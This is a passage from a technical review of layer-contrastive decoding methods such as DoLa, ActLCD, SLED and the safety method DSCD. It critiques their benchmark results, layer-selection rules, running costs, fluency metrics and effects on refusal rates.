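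so the best of 16 layers would often change between samples even if all the layers were equally good.

### Fixed layers often do better

Chuang and colleagues tested all three options on TruthfulQA. The table shows MC3, the average percentage of true answers that score higher than every false one.

| Contrast layer | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 19.2 | 20.8 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
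| Embedding only | 30.1 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 31.2 |
| Chosen per token from all even-numbered layers | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| Chosen per token within a validated range | 32.1 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 34.3 |
| One validated layer | 40.0 | 38.4 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

The fixed layer scored highest in three of the four models. Choosing among all layers was hardly better than always using the embedding, probably because the embedding is the most divergent layer for most ordinary words. DSCD's search for the hallucination layer also covers all layers, so it may have the same weakness.

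On FACTOR, the fixed layer beat the range in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Chuang and colleagues selected the layer on news and tested it on Wikipedia, and vice versa, so the choice carried over to a different kind of text. On the reasoning tests StrategyQA and GSM8K, the range did better in seven of eight comparisons. Chuang and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent, but in the eighth, LLaMA-13B solved 19.5% of the GSM8K problems with a fixed layer and 18.0% with the range.

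They defend the per-token rule by showing that randomly chosen layers do worse. This is a weak comparison because a designer who dropped the rule would use a fixed layer chosen by validation.

### The best range depends on the task and the model

Sakai and colleagues repeated DoLa's validation on ten models in 2026. The table gives the ranges it selected in six of them.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
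|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16–31 | 0–15 |
| LLaMA-65B | 60–79 | 0–19 |
| Gemma-7B | 14–27 | 14–27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0–15 | 0–15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–15 | 16–31 |
| Phi-2 | 16–31 | 0–15 |

The original LLaMA models use upper layers on TruthfulQA and lower layers on FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues explain this by the length of the answers. TruthfulQA's short answers consist largely of the key fact, while FACTOR's long sentences contain many ordinary words that don't need a contrast with the upper layers. This explanation fails for Llama-3.1-8B, which uses lower layers on TruthfulQA and upper layers on FACTOR, and for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which use the same range for both tests.

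The reversal in Llama-3.1-8B may mean little. DoLa scored 30.6% on MC3 with the lower half of the layers, and one of Sakai and colleagues' own rules, described below, scored 30.6% with the upper half. If the two halves perform about equally well, the choice between them depends on tiny differences in validation scores.

Zhang and colleagues also found that which half of the layers worked better varied between models on the same reasoning test, so a designer can't copy a range from one model to another. For a safety method, the validation data should also include jailbreaks, since a range tuned on trivia questions may not suit them.

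### How dynamic the per-token choice is

DoLa can select a different layer for each token, but in Sakai and colleagues' TruthfulQA test of LLaMA-7B it mostly selected layer 16, the lowest layer in the validated range. But when Chuang and colleagues allowed all even-numbered layers in their test on news text, layer 16 was the most divergent for none of the tokens in names and only 0.2% of the others.

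The lower boundary of the range thus largely determines the contrast layer. Using validation to choose between the two halves of LLaMA-7B is nearly the same as choosing between layer 16 and layer 0, and layer 30 did much better than either on TruthfulQA. Selecting the layer with the greatest divergence favours the lowest candidate partly because early-exit predictions there tend to be flat, as *PruneCD* measured in a later Llama model.

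*Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) selects the lower layer by the entropy of each layer's own prediction, without comparing it with the final layer's. Unlike JSD, entropy can distinguish a flat prediction from a confident wrong one.

### Choosing layers by attention

Sakai and colleagues replaced DoLa's rule with three rules based on attention. At each layer, an attention head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Averaging the weights over the heads in layer $j$ gives a distribution $a_j$ of the layer's attention over the text. The first rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, measured by JSD. The second picks the layer with the highest attention entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread, and the third picks the layer with the lowest.

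For a text of four tokens, equal attention weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.24 bits. The minimum-entropy rule would select the layer with the second set of weights. Sakai and colleagues suggest that such concentrated attention may mean the layer relies on specific evidence.

In LLaMA-7B, the minimum-entropy rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30 on TruthfulQA and layers 8 to 14 on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR. The rule based on attention JSD, like DoLa, picked layer 16 in over 80% of cases on TruthfulQA. The table shows MC3 scores as percentages.

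| Model | DoLa | Attention JSD | Maximum entropy | Minimum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.9 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 32.7 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 31.1 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.9 | 30.1 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
| Phi-2 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 34.8 |

The minimum-entropy rule improved on DoLa by 6 points in LLaMA-7B and 4.5 points in Phi-2, but its MC1 score, which counts only the best answer, fell in both models. In LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-65B, the maximum-entropy rule did slightly better than the minimum-entropy rule, so it is doubtful that concentrated attention reliably indicates a good contrast layer.

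The gain in LLaMA-7B may come from using deeper layers rather than choosing a layer for each token. Sakai and colleagues didn't test a fixed layer, but in Chuang and colleagues' experiments, always subtracting layer 30 raised MC3 by 7.9 points over DoLa, more than the minimum-entropy rule did. Sakai and colleagues got the same 7.9-point gain by using the attention of head 6 alone, but they evaluated it on the questions they had used to find it. Head 6 also ranked first in three of five random subsets of 100 questions, so its advantage isn't pure chance, but these subsets came from the same test.

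For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the selection rules gave almost identical scores, even when they chose layers from opposite halves of the model. Flat predictions from the inner layers would explain this, because it wouldn't matter which of those layers a rule selected. If that is the cause, a better selection rule can't help these models unless the method also changes how it reads predictions from the inner layers.

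### Learning when to apply the contrast

Active layer-contrastive decoding (ActLCD), by Zhang and colleagues, keeps DoLa's contrast but learns when to switch it on. At each token, a small policy network sets a switch $a_t$ to 1 or 0:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(a_t\,F(x) + (1-a_t)\log q_N(x)\bigr),$$

where $F$ is DoLa's score with its cut-off. When the switch is 0, the model decodes normally.

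To train the policy, Zhang and colleagues recorded hidden states and predictions while a model wrote answers, and GPT-4o marked the false passages by comparing the answers with references. From these marks they labelled each token according to whether it needed the contrast. The policy first learned to imitate the labels. It then learned by reinforcement learning to earn the highest total reward over a whole answer, with these rewards:

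| | Contrast on | Contrast off |
|---|---|---|
| Token needs it | +1 | −5 |
| Token doesn't need it | −1 | +2 |

If a token needs the contrast with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ for switching it on and $2(1-p) - 5p = 2 - 7p$ for leaving it off. Ignoring effects on later tokens, switching it on gives the higher expected reward when $p$ is greater than one third. The rewards therefore lead the policy to use the contrast on some tokens that don't need it in order to miss fewer errors.

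ActLCD beat both ordinary decoding and DoLa on StrategyQA and GSM8K in all five general-purpose models. Its gains over ordinary decoding ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 points on StrategyQA and from 0.5 to 7.2 on GSM8K. In GLM-4-9B, where DoLa lowered the share of true and informative TruthfulQA answers, ActLCD raised it by 1.3 points to 57.4%. ActLCD raised the share of true claims in long replies by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, and GLM-4-9B made fewer true claims per reply.

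Zhang and colleagues also asked nine models to recommend software packages and counted the recommended packages that don't exist. ActLCD lowered the rate of nonexistent packages in all nine models for Python and in eight for JavaScript, while DoLa raised the JavaScript rate in five. These results support the idea that contrasting layers at every token does harm. But the annotation prompts use questions from the same benchmarks as the tests, so part of ActLCD's advantage over DoLa may come from training on similar questions.

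A simpler switch, which applied the contrast only when the model was confident, did worse than ordinary decoding on StrategyQA in four of the five models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidence is not enough to decide when to apply the contrast. But they tested the less promising version of the switch, because the cut-off already prevents the contrast from changing a very confident prediction. Applying the contrast only when the model is uncertain would be a fairer test.

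A similar policy for safety would need labels for harmful tokens, and DSCD would lose its advantage of working without training.

### Using several layers or the whole stack

SLED (self logits evolution decoding), which Jianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses earlier layers to adjust the final logits without replacing them by a ratio. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes the adjustment as an approximate gradient step. In simplified form,

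$$\ell'(x) = \ell_N(x) + \alpha\, g(x),$$

where $\ell_N$ are the final layer's logits, $g$ is the direction suggested by the contrast with earlier layers, and α is the "evolution rate" (not the α of the plausibility cut-off). Only the most probable tokens take part. If α is small, the result stays close to ordinary decoding, whereas DoLa's ratio can discard the final layer's preferences entirely.

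The results in Zhang and colleagues' comparison fit this description. On StrategyQA, SLED stayed within one point of ordinary decoding in all five models. However, raising α from 2 to 3 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from about 57% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues tuned SLED on GSM8K, but the score they report there for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is 69.0%, 1.4 points below ordinary decoding. Their tuning table includes a setting that scored 70.4%, the same as ordinary decoding.

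END, from *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025), works without selecting a contrast layer. It follows each likely token's probability through the layers, rescales the values to sum to 1, and computes their entropy. Suppose the rescaled values at four layers are (0.01, 0.01, 0.08, 0.90) for one token and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for another. The entropy is 0.56 bits for the first token and 2 bits for the second. END treats the first token's sharp rise as a sign of factual knowledge and favours that token.

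Entropy ignores the order of the values, so a token whose probability fell from 0.90 to 0.01 would get the same 0.56 bits. END therefore also requires a high final probability. Using the same measure for safety could be risky, because a harmful word's probability can also rise sharply in the last layers. *LayerCake*, which also aims to improve factual accuracy, makes the contrast depend on the token as well as the layer.

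### Locating or fixing DSCD's toxic layer

DSCD has two modes. In MODE-1, Dong and colleagues locate the toxic layer for each request by comparing hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer. In MODE-2, they always use the layer that MODE-1 selected most often in the same model. The safety and hallucination layers change from token to token in both modes.

MODE-1 is hard to use outside a benchmark. SafeEdit supplies both answers for every request, but a deployed model would first have to obtain them. Once it had a safe answer, it could give that to the user. MODE-2 needs answer pairs only while the designer is choosing the layer.

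The table gives average defence success on SafeEdit in per cent.

| Model and judge | MODE-1 | MODE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat, RoBERTa | 65.93 | 62.12 |
| Llama2-7b-chat-uncensored, RoBERTa | 50.86 | 49.71 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1, RoBERTa | 51.26 | 48.07 |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct, RoBERTa | 57.93 | 57.78 (printed as 56.30) |
| Llama2-7b-chat, GPT-4o | 45.72 | 44.49 |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct, GPT-4o | 41.63 | 42.04 |

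Fixing the toxic layer lowered scores by at most 3.8 points, in Llama2-7b-chat. That drop is just over twice its standard error if the replies are independent, and the 3.2-point drop in Mistral could be due to chance. In models with further safety training, MODE-2 sometimes scored higher than MODE-1. For example, with RoBERTa as the judge, Qwen2 trained by DPO scored 58.4% with MODE-2 and 54.0% with MODE-1.

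Even the loss in Llama2-7b-chat may not come from fixing the toxic layer. MODE-2 also narrows the candidates for the safety and hallucination layers from the whole stack to layers 0, 2, 15, 28 and 31 in the Llama and Mistral models, and layers 0, 2, 15 and 27 in Qwen2. To separate the two changes, Dong and colleagues would have to fix the toxic layer while keeping all the candidates for the other two. Since MODE-1 already chose layer 28 for most requests in Llama2-7b-chat, the smaller set of candidates could account for much of the difference.

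### Running costs

Early exit applies the output head once per candidate layer. With $n$ candidates, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and hidden states of length $d$, this takes $n \times V \times d$ multiplications per token. An ordinary decoding step takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. For LLaMA-7B, $V$ is 32,000 and $d$ is 4,096, so each candidate adds 131 million multiplications, or about 2% of a step. The next table compares this estimate with measured slowdowns.

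| Method and model | Inner layers decoded | Estimated extra work | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, LLaMA-7B | 8 | 16% | 6% |
| DoLa, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 52% | 33% |
| DSCD MODE-2, Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 5 | 9% | 5% |
| DSCD MODE-2, Qwen2-7b-instruct | 4 | 29% | 16% |
| DSCD MODE-1, Llama2-7b-chat | 32 | 62% | – |
| DSCD MODE-1, Qwen2-7b-instruct | 28 | 200% | – |

The estimate ignores the JSD calculation and time spent on anything other than multiplication, but it ranks the measured cases correctly. It also explains why layer contrast takes more computation in newer models. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 have vocabularies of about 128,000 and 152,000 tokens, so each early exit takes at least four times as much computation as in the first LLaMA models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DoLa was 2% to 56% slower than ordinary decoding, and ActLCD took 3% to 5% longer than DoLa. ActLCD saves no time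 when its switch is off, because the policy still needs the inner layers' predictions.

The attention-entropy rules avoid most early exits because they compare attention weights and then decode only the selected layer. On LLaMA-7B they took 1.15 to 1.20 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 1.24 times for DoLa. But optimised attention code usually doesn't store attention weights, so the saving could disappear in a production system.

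Dong and colleagues give no running time for MODE-1. MODE-2 increased the running time from 74.52 to 86.51 seconds in Qwen2 and from 76.87 to 80.47 seconds in Mistral. They report conflicting times for MODE-2 in the uncensored Llama-2, with 56.54 seconds in one table (14% less than ordinary decoding) and 69.54 seconds in another (6% more). Their claim that DSCD adds only about 2.17% to the running time probably relies on the lower figure, because the average increase over the three models is 2.2% with 56.54 seconds and 8.8% with 69.54.

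These times also depend on the length of the replies. Dong and colleagues point out that models trained by SFT tend to stop earlier, which explains why the uncensored Llama-2 took only 33.05 seconds after SFT and 29.31 with DSCD added. In Qwen2, adding DSCD increased the time from 75.67 to 104.25 seconds (38%) after SFT and from 74.94 to 105.62 seconds (41%) after DPO. These increases are hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' statement that combining DSCD with SFT or DPO adds no significant delay.

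The DSCD paper suggests skipping layer selection when speed matters most. With all three layers fixed, DSCD would need three early exits per token, about 6% extra work in Llama-2 by the estimate above. The paper reports no safety results for this version, so it is unknown how much DSCD gains from choosing the other two layers at every token.

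## Fluency and helpfulness under different layer choices

A decoding method that makes replies safer can also make them worse in at least four ways. The text may become less fluent, meaning less grammatical and coherent. It may become less varied and repeat the same phrases. It may read well but not do what the user asked. The model may also become more likely to refuse harmless requests. For almost every setting of DSCD, Dong and colleagues report only one score for these qualities. They call it fluency and use it to evaluate "the helpfulness of generation", but its formula measures only variety of wording.

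### What the fluency score measures

The score comes from research on editing facts in language models, where a bad edit can make a model repeat itself. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. If $f_n(w)$ is the share of a text's n-grams that are $w$, the score combines the entropies for pairs and triples of words:

$$H_n = -\sum_w f_n(w)\log_2 f_n(w), \qquad \text{fluency} = \tfrac{1}{3}H_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}H_3.$$

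*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), a paper on editing, gives the weights as 2/3 and 4/3, which would double every value. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the score as a weighted average, which gives the weights above. Dong and colleagues report no formula, but their values fit the weighted average. With those weights, a score of 7.33 corresponds to about 160 equally frequent n-grams, which is reasonable for replies of up to 300 tokens. With the doubled weights, it would correspond to only 13.

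Three artificial texts show what raises the score. One is the refusal "I am sorry but I cannot help with that", and another is nonsense made of 180 words in random order with no word pair repeated.

| Text | Words | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal, once | 9 | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| The refusal, 20 times in a row | 180 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Varied nonsense | 180 | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.48 |

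The nonsense scores highest, and repeating the refusal 20 times scores slightly higher than giving it once. For texts without repetition, the score depends only on length, and halving the length lowers it by about 1. A safety method that replaces long harmful answers with short refusals therefore gets a lower score even if every reply is well written.

Perplexity would detect the nonsense. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

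$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

Random words are hard to predict, so their perplexity is high. But a sentence that has already occurred ten times is easy to predict, so the repeated refusal would get an excellent perplexity score. The two measures have opposite weaknesses, and an evaluation needs both. A separate model should compute the perplexity, because the model under test would assign higher perplexity to any text that departs from its ordinary decoding.

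Human raters can notice both faults. In *ContextBench* (2025), five people rated the fluency of 80 short texts from four methods. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, which equals negative log perplexity. The ratings covered the whole scale, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so perplexity might agree less well with people on replies that differ only slightly in quality.

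### Fluency in the layer ablation

The next table shows each DSCD variant's fluency score on Llama2-7b-chat alongside its gain in average defence success over ordinary decoding. $H$, $S$ and $T$ again stand for the hallucination, safety and toxic layers.

| Layers in the denominator | Fluency score | Safety gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 7.33 | 0 |
| $H - S$ | 6.95 | +4.1 |
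| $H - S + T$ | 6.87 | +8.4 |
| $H - S + T$, toxic layer fixed in advance | 6.71 | +4.6 |
| $H$ | 6.62 | +2.5 |
| $H + T$ | 6.33 | +3.3 |
| $T$ | 6.22 | +4.2 |
| $S - H - T$ (signs reversed) | 5.88 | −1.0 |

The full combination is better on both measures than the fixed-layer version, $H$, $H+T$, $T$ and the reversed version. The only exceptions are ordinary decoding and $H-S$, which have higher fluency scores. The advantage of $H-S$ is only 0.08, and Dong and colleagues give no error estimates for fluency. If the scores of single replies have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 70 replies has a standard error of 0.12, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

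A deployed model needs a toxic layer fixed in advance, which changes the comparison. The fixed-layer version is 0.5 points safer than $H-S$ but scores 0.24 lower on fluency, so neither is better on both measures. DSCD still has to locate the toxic layer when $T$ is dropped from the denominator, because it uses that layer to find the safety layer.

Both variants that subtract $S$ from the denominator score higher on fluency than the same variants without it (6.95 against 6.62, and 6.87 against 6.33). Cancellation may explain this for $H-S$. If the code combines logits and the same layer is both $H$ and $S$, nothing remains to subtract, and the model decodes normally apart from the cut-off. But cancellation in the full combination would leave only $T$, which scores 0.65 lower on fluency than the full combination. So $H$ and $S$ probably don't cancel at most tokens, unless the different samples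 of requests explain the gap.

More refusals could explain much of the fluency loss for the full combination, but not for the other variants. Suppose every additional safe reply is the nine-word refusal and replaces a 180-word answer with no repetition. A safety gain of 8.4 points would then lower the average fluency score by $0.084 \times (7.48 - 2.87) = 0.39$, most of the actual 0.46. For $T$ alone, the same calculation gives 0.19, while the actual loss is 1.11. The reversed version lost 1.45 without becoming safer. These variants must have made replies shorter or more repetitive beyond the added refusals. Average reply lengths would show which.

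### Fluency in other models

DSCD lowered the fluency score in every model on SafeEdit, whether it located the toxic layer for each request (MODE-1) or used a fixed one (MODE-2).

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DSCD MODE-1 | DSCD MODE-2 | DINM | DINM with DSCD MODE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 7.33 | 6.87 | 6.71 | 5.85 | 5.11 |
| Llama2-7b-chat-uncensored | 6.85 | 6.37 | 6.42 | – | – |
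| Qwen2-7b-instruct | 7.82 | 7.49 | 7.00 | 6.37 | 6.14 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 7.22 | 6.03 | 6.17 | 4.57 | 4.51 |

Mistral's loss of 1.19 is the largest. In a text without repetition, it would mean 56% fewer words. Mistral lost more than twice as much as Llama2-7b-chat for about the same safety gain, so extra refusals are unlikely to explain the larger loss. One possible cause is Mistral's toxic layer, layer 31 of 32, whose prediction may be too similar to the final one for a useful contrast.

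DINM, which edits the model's weights, lowered the scores further. Wang and colleagues confirm that DINM often makes a model repeat sentences, so Dong and colleagues' claim that DSCD keeps text more fluent is plausible. But adding DSCD to DINM reduced Llama2-7b-chat's score by another 0.74, so the safest combination also has the lowest score for that model.

DSCD compares less well with methods that train the model further. On the uncensored Llama-2, DPO scored higher than DSCD on fluency (6.99 against 6.37) and improved safety more. SFT reduced the fluency score to 4.29, but it also halved the running time, so shorter replies probably explain much of the drop.

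The claim that DSCD improves fluency comes from a separate comparison with SafeDecoding on Llama2-7b-chat. In that comparison, DSCD raised the fluency score on SafeEdit from 7.22 to 7.40 and changed it by between −0.01 and +0.04 on the four other sets of requests. In the main results, however, DSCD lowered the score on SafeEdit from 7.33 to 6.71 for the same model and mode. SafeDecoding scored almost the same there, at 6.68.

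Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. For Mistral without any defence, Wang and colleagues report 5.34 and Dong and colleagues report 7.22. This gap is larger than any effect of DSCD and could come from different limits on reply length.

### Do internal constraints keep text fluent?

Dong and colleagues argue that DSCD preserves fluency because the internal constraints and the original tokens "are sampled from the same distribution". This is incorrect, because DSCD reads a separate probability distribution at each inner layer without sampling tokens from it, and two of its three selection rules select for the largest divergence. *PruneCD* found that such a distribution can be almost uniform even when the final layer gives a few words most of the probability. If an inner layer had the same distribution as the final one, subtracting it would make all plausible words equally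 likely.

The ablation also contradicts the argument that constraints from inside a model keep text varied. The reversed version uses the same three layers of the same model, yet it has the lowest fluency score. The layers and signs evidently have to be suitable too.

The plausibility cut-off is a more likely reason why the text remains readable, since it excludes words with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. But it checks each word separately, so a whole reply can still drift away from natural text. Suppose a 300-token reply contains 60 places where the method picks a word with exactly a tenth of the top word's probability, which the cut-off allows. If the other words are as predictable as before, the average log-probability falls by $60 \ln 10 / 300 = 0.46$, and the perplexity is 1.6 times as high.

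With sampling, the cut-off alone may improve the text. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* reports that in models that describe images, the cut-off without contrast gave the largest gains on several benchmarks. Dong and colleagues don't state whether they sampled or decoded greedily. Running DSCD with a flat denominator would measure what the cut-off contributes. Replacing the denominator with random noise would show whether the inner layers do more than disturb the choice among plausible words.

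### Repetition

DoLa subtracts layers that hold much of the model's knowledge of grammar, so Chuang and colleagues expected it to produce ungrammatical text. They didn't observe this, but DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. They therefore added a repetition penalty, which divides a token's positive score by 1.2 if the token has already appeared. For example, a repeated token's score of 6 drops to 5, below a new token's score of 5.5. The penalty helped DoLa but not ordinary decoding on reasoning tests, so subtracting layers probably caused much of the repetition.

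The choice of layer may explain why. On reasoning tests, DoLa contrasts the final layer with lower layers, including the embedding, whose prediction depends only on the current token. Dividing by that prediction favours words that the rest of the context makes likely, especially words that have already appeared. DSCD's hallucination layer is also mostly the embedding in Llama2-7b-chat and Mistral, so the same problem could arise with those models. Dong and colleagues don't mention a repetition penalty.

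Contrasting layers can also reduce repetition. In *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested autocontrastive decoding on the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They trained an extra output head for layer 12 with the rest of the model frozen, then subtracted that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's. They used the same cut-off of 0.1, but tokens below it kept their original probabilities instead of dropping to zero.

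The model generated continuations of up to 100 tokens from the first 32 words of Wikipedia passages. Diversity measures how rarely n-grams repeat, and coherence measures how similar the continuation is in meaning to the prompt. Each cell shows the score without the contrast, then with it.

| Decoding rule | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.21 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 0.20 → 0.57 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
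| Sampling from the top 50 tokens | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.55 |

The contrast removed loops that greedy decoding had produced, such as "the building blocks of the building blocks". When GPT-2 Medium used ordinary decoding, human judges preferred the text of GPT-2 XL, a model four times its size, twice as often. They rated GPT-2 Medium slightly above GPT-2 XL when it used the contrast.

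The difference from DoLa probably comes from the choice of contrast layer. Layer 12's hidden state already incorporates the context, and the predictions from its trained head also tend to be repetitive, so subtracting them penalises repetition. Subtracting the embedding's prediction doesn't have this effect because that prediction lacks the same tendency. This suggests that a method should contrast with a layer that has the fault the method aims to remove and whose output head can express that fault.

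Gera and colleagues also measured text generated from each layer alone. Coherence rose steadily towards the top layers, but diversity rose and fell. They suggest that text from lower layers may be varied but unrelated to the prompt, while text from higher layers may stay on topic but repeat itself. They therefore call n-gram repetition only a partial measure of quality. The same limitation applies to DSCD's fluency score.

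The contrast improved perplexity from 18.3 to 15.4 on LAMBADA, where the model must predict a word from the wider context, but did not improve it on general Wikipedia text. These gains may not carry over to current chat models, which repeat themselves far less than GPT-2 Medium does.

For DoLa, Chuang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the grammar and cohesion of answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, ignoring factual accuracy. With DoLa, the average rose from 6.44 to 6.96 for LLaMA-7B, from 7.06 to 7.98 for 13B and from 6.89 to 7.84 for 33B, but was almost unchanged for 65B (8.04 and 8.01). These ratings fit the task better than an n-gram score. However, the models sampled their answers, so DoLa's cut-off for unlikely tokens may account for some of the improvement.

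### Edits at early and late layers

DSCD changes only the output probabilities. A method that changes the activations inside a model alters the input to every later layer, so layer depth could matter differently. Most of the evidence comes from weight edits, which change activations indirectly. Wang and colleagues compared DINM's edit of the toxic layer with the same edit of a random layer, and with the sentence that DINM adds to each request, used alone. They also measured the percentage of trivia questions answered correctly.

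| Setting | Llama2-7b-chat, fluency | Llama2-7b-chat, trivia | Mistral-7b-v0.1, fluency | Mistral-7b-v0.1, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.66 | 55.2 | 5.34 | 51.2 |
| Added sentence only | 6.58 | 52.3 | 5.89 | 40.8 |
| Random layer edited | 6.28 | 45.3 | 5.31 | 48.9 |
| Toxic layer edited | 5.28 | 53.4 | 4.58 | 47.5 |

Editing the toxic layer reduced fluency more than editing a random one. Late edits may reduce variety more, since the toxic layer is usually near the top and a random layer is on average in the middle. But the toxic-layer edit also made the models safer, and more refusals that resemble each other would lower the fluency score too. In Llama2-7b-chat, however, editing a random layer reduced trivia accuracy much more than editing the toxic layer did. The added sentence, which made Mistral much safer without an edit, reduced its trivia accuracy by 10 points but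 raised its fluency score.

Zhao and colleagues' layer-specific editing showed no clear trend with layer depth either. In Mistral, editing one middle layer reduced helpfulness less than editing one early or late layer. Editing layers 2 to 9 together reduced it most, so the number of layers edited may matter as much as their depth. The strength of the change also matters, since Li and colleagues got repetitive nonsense when they amplified the safety layers too strongly. A direct test would apply activation changes of equal relative size at early and late layers and compare the resulting text at equal safety.

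### Helpfulness on harmless requests

The fluency score is a poor substitute for a test of helpfulness. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DPO eliminated most of Mistral's trivia accuracy but lowered its fluency score only from 5.60 to 5.38. SFT barely changed Llama2-7b-chat's trivia accuracy but lowered its fluency score from 6.16 to 3.27.

Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on two sets of harmless requests. On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, ChatGPT judged whether each reply was better than one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, or from GPT-4o. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o judged whether the answers were true. The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding and then for DSCD.

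| Model | Better than text-davinci-003 | Better than GPT-4o | True on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat-uncensored | 5.97 → 7.00 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 19.40 → 20.40 |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | 39.30 → 41.79 | 1.49 → 2.99 | 43.07 → 48.02 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 2.34 → 3.91 | 0.78 → 1.56 | 5.97 → 10.95 |

No score fell, which is some evidence against a large loss of helpfulness. But judging from the percentages, each model appears to have been tested on only about 130 to 200 requests, and no single gain exceeds twice its standard error. Mistral's first result fits a change from 3 to 5 wins out of 128. The 2.03% average improvement that Dong and colleagues report combines win rates with truthfulness, which are on different scales. They also leave out Llama2-7b-chat, the model in their ablation, so it is unknown which layer combination keeps replies most helpful.

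*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows that the choice of layer can affect how many correct answers a model keeps. It applied layer contrast to 200 factual questions that a model confidently got wrong and 200 that it confidently got right, and required the model to keep at least 97% of its correct answers. In Mistral-7B, contrasting with layer 30 at a strength of 0.5 corrected 7 errors but lost 23 correct answers. Layer 20 corrected 22 errors and lost 16 correct answers, which was a net gain but still broke the requirement. At layer 31, which is DSCD's toxic layer in this model, the same strength corrected 3 errors and lost 6 correct answers, so a contrast near the top can do more harm than good even when it changes few answers.

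### Willingness to answer

The comparison with SafeDecoding contains the only evidence on whether DSCD makes a model refuse harmless requests. For AlpacaEval, Dong and colleagues list 93.88 for undefended Llama2-7b-chat, 91.84 for DSCD and 77.55 for SafeDecoding. The column is labelled attack success rate, where lower is better, but AlpacaEval contains no attacks. The values are probably the percentage of requests that the model answered, which would make higher values better. A program that counts every reply without a refusal as a successful attack would produce that percentage.

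On this reading, the values correspond to 46, 45 and 38 answers out of 49 requests, so DSCD caused one additional refusal and SafeDecoding caused eight. The difference between the two methods is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive at best. If the heading were correct, the ranking would be reversed.

DoLa made models answer more often on TruthfulQA. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, and Chuang and colleagues report the percentage of questions on which each model gave this reply.

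| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Contrast with LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.9 | 0.6 | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.7 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 38.1 | 8.2 | 62.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 19.1 | 4.8 | 44.6 |

Contrasting with a smaller model instead made the stock reply more common. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger models follow the instruction better than LLaMA-7B, so subtracting LLaMA-7B's prediction amplifies the reply. With DoLa, the inner layers may already predict the reply, because predictions of phrases copied from the prompt tend to settle by the middle layers. Subtracting those layers would then make the reply less likely. A safety method could weaken refusals in the same way if its contrast layers already predict them.

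Dong and colleagues include no benchmark for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous. AlpacaEval is a weak substitute because most of its instructions don't resemble harmful ones. Li and colleagues' harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs would be a better test. Llama2-7b-chat normally refuses almost a quarter of them, so the test could detect either an increase or a decrease in refusals. Running it for every row of the ablation would show whether the full combination has the best balance of safety and helpfulness, or only of safety and varied wording.
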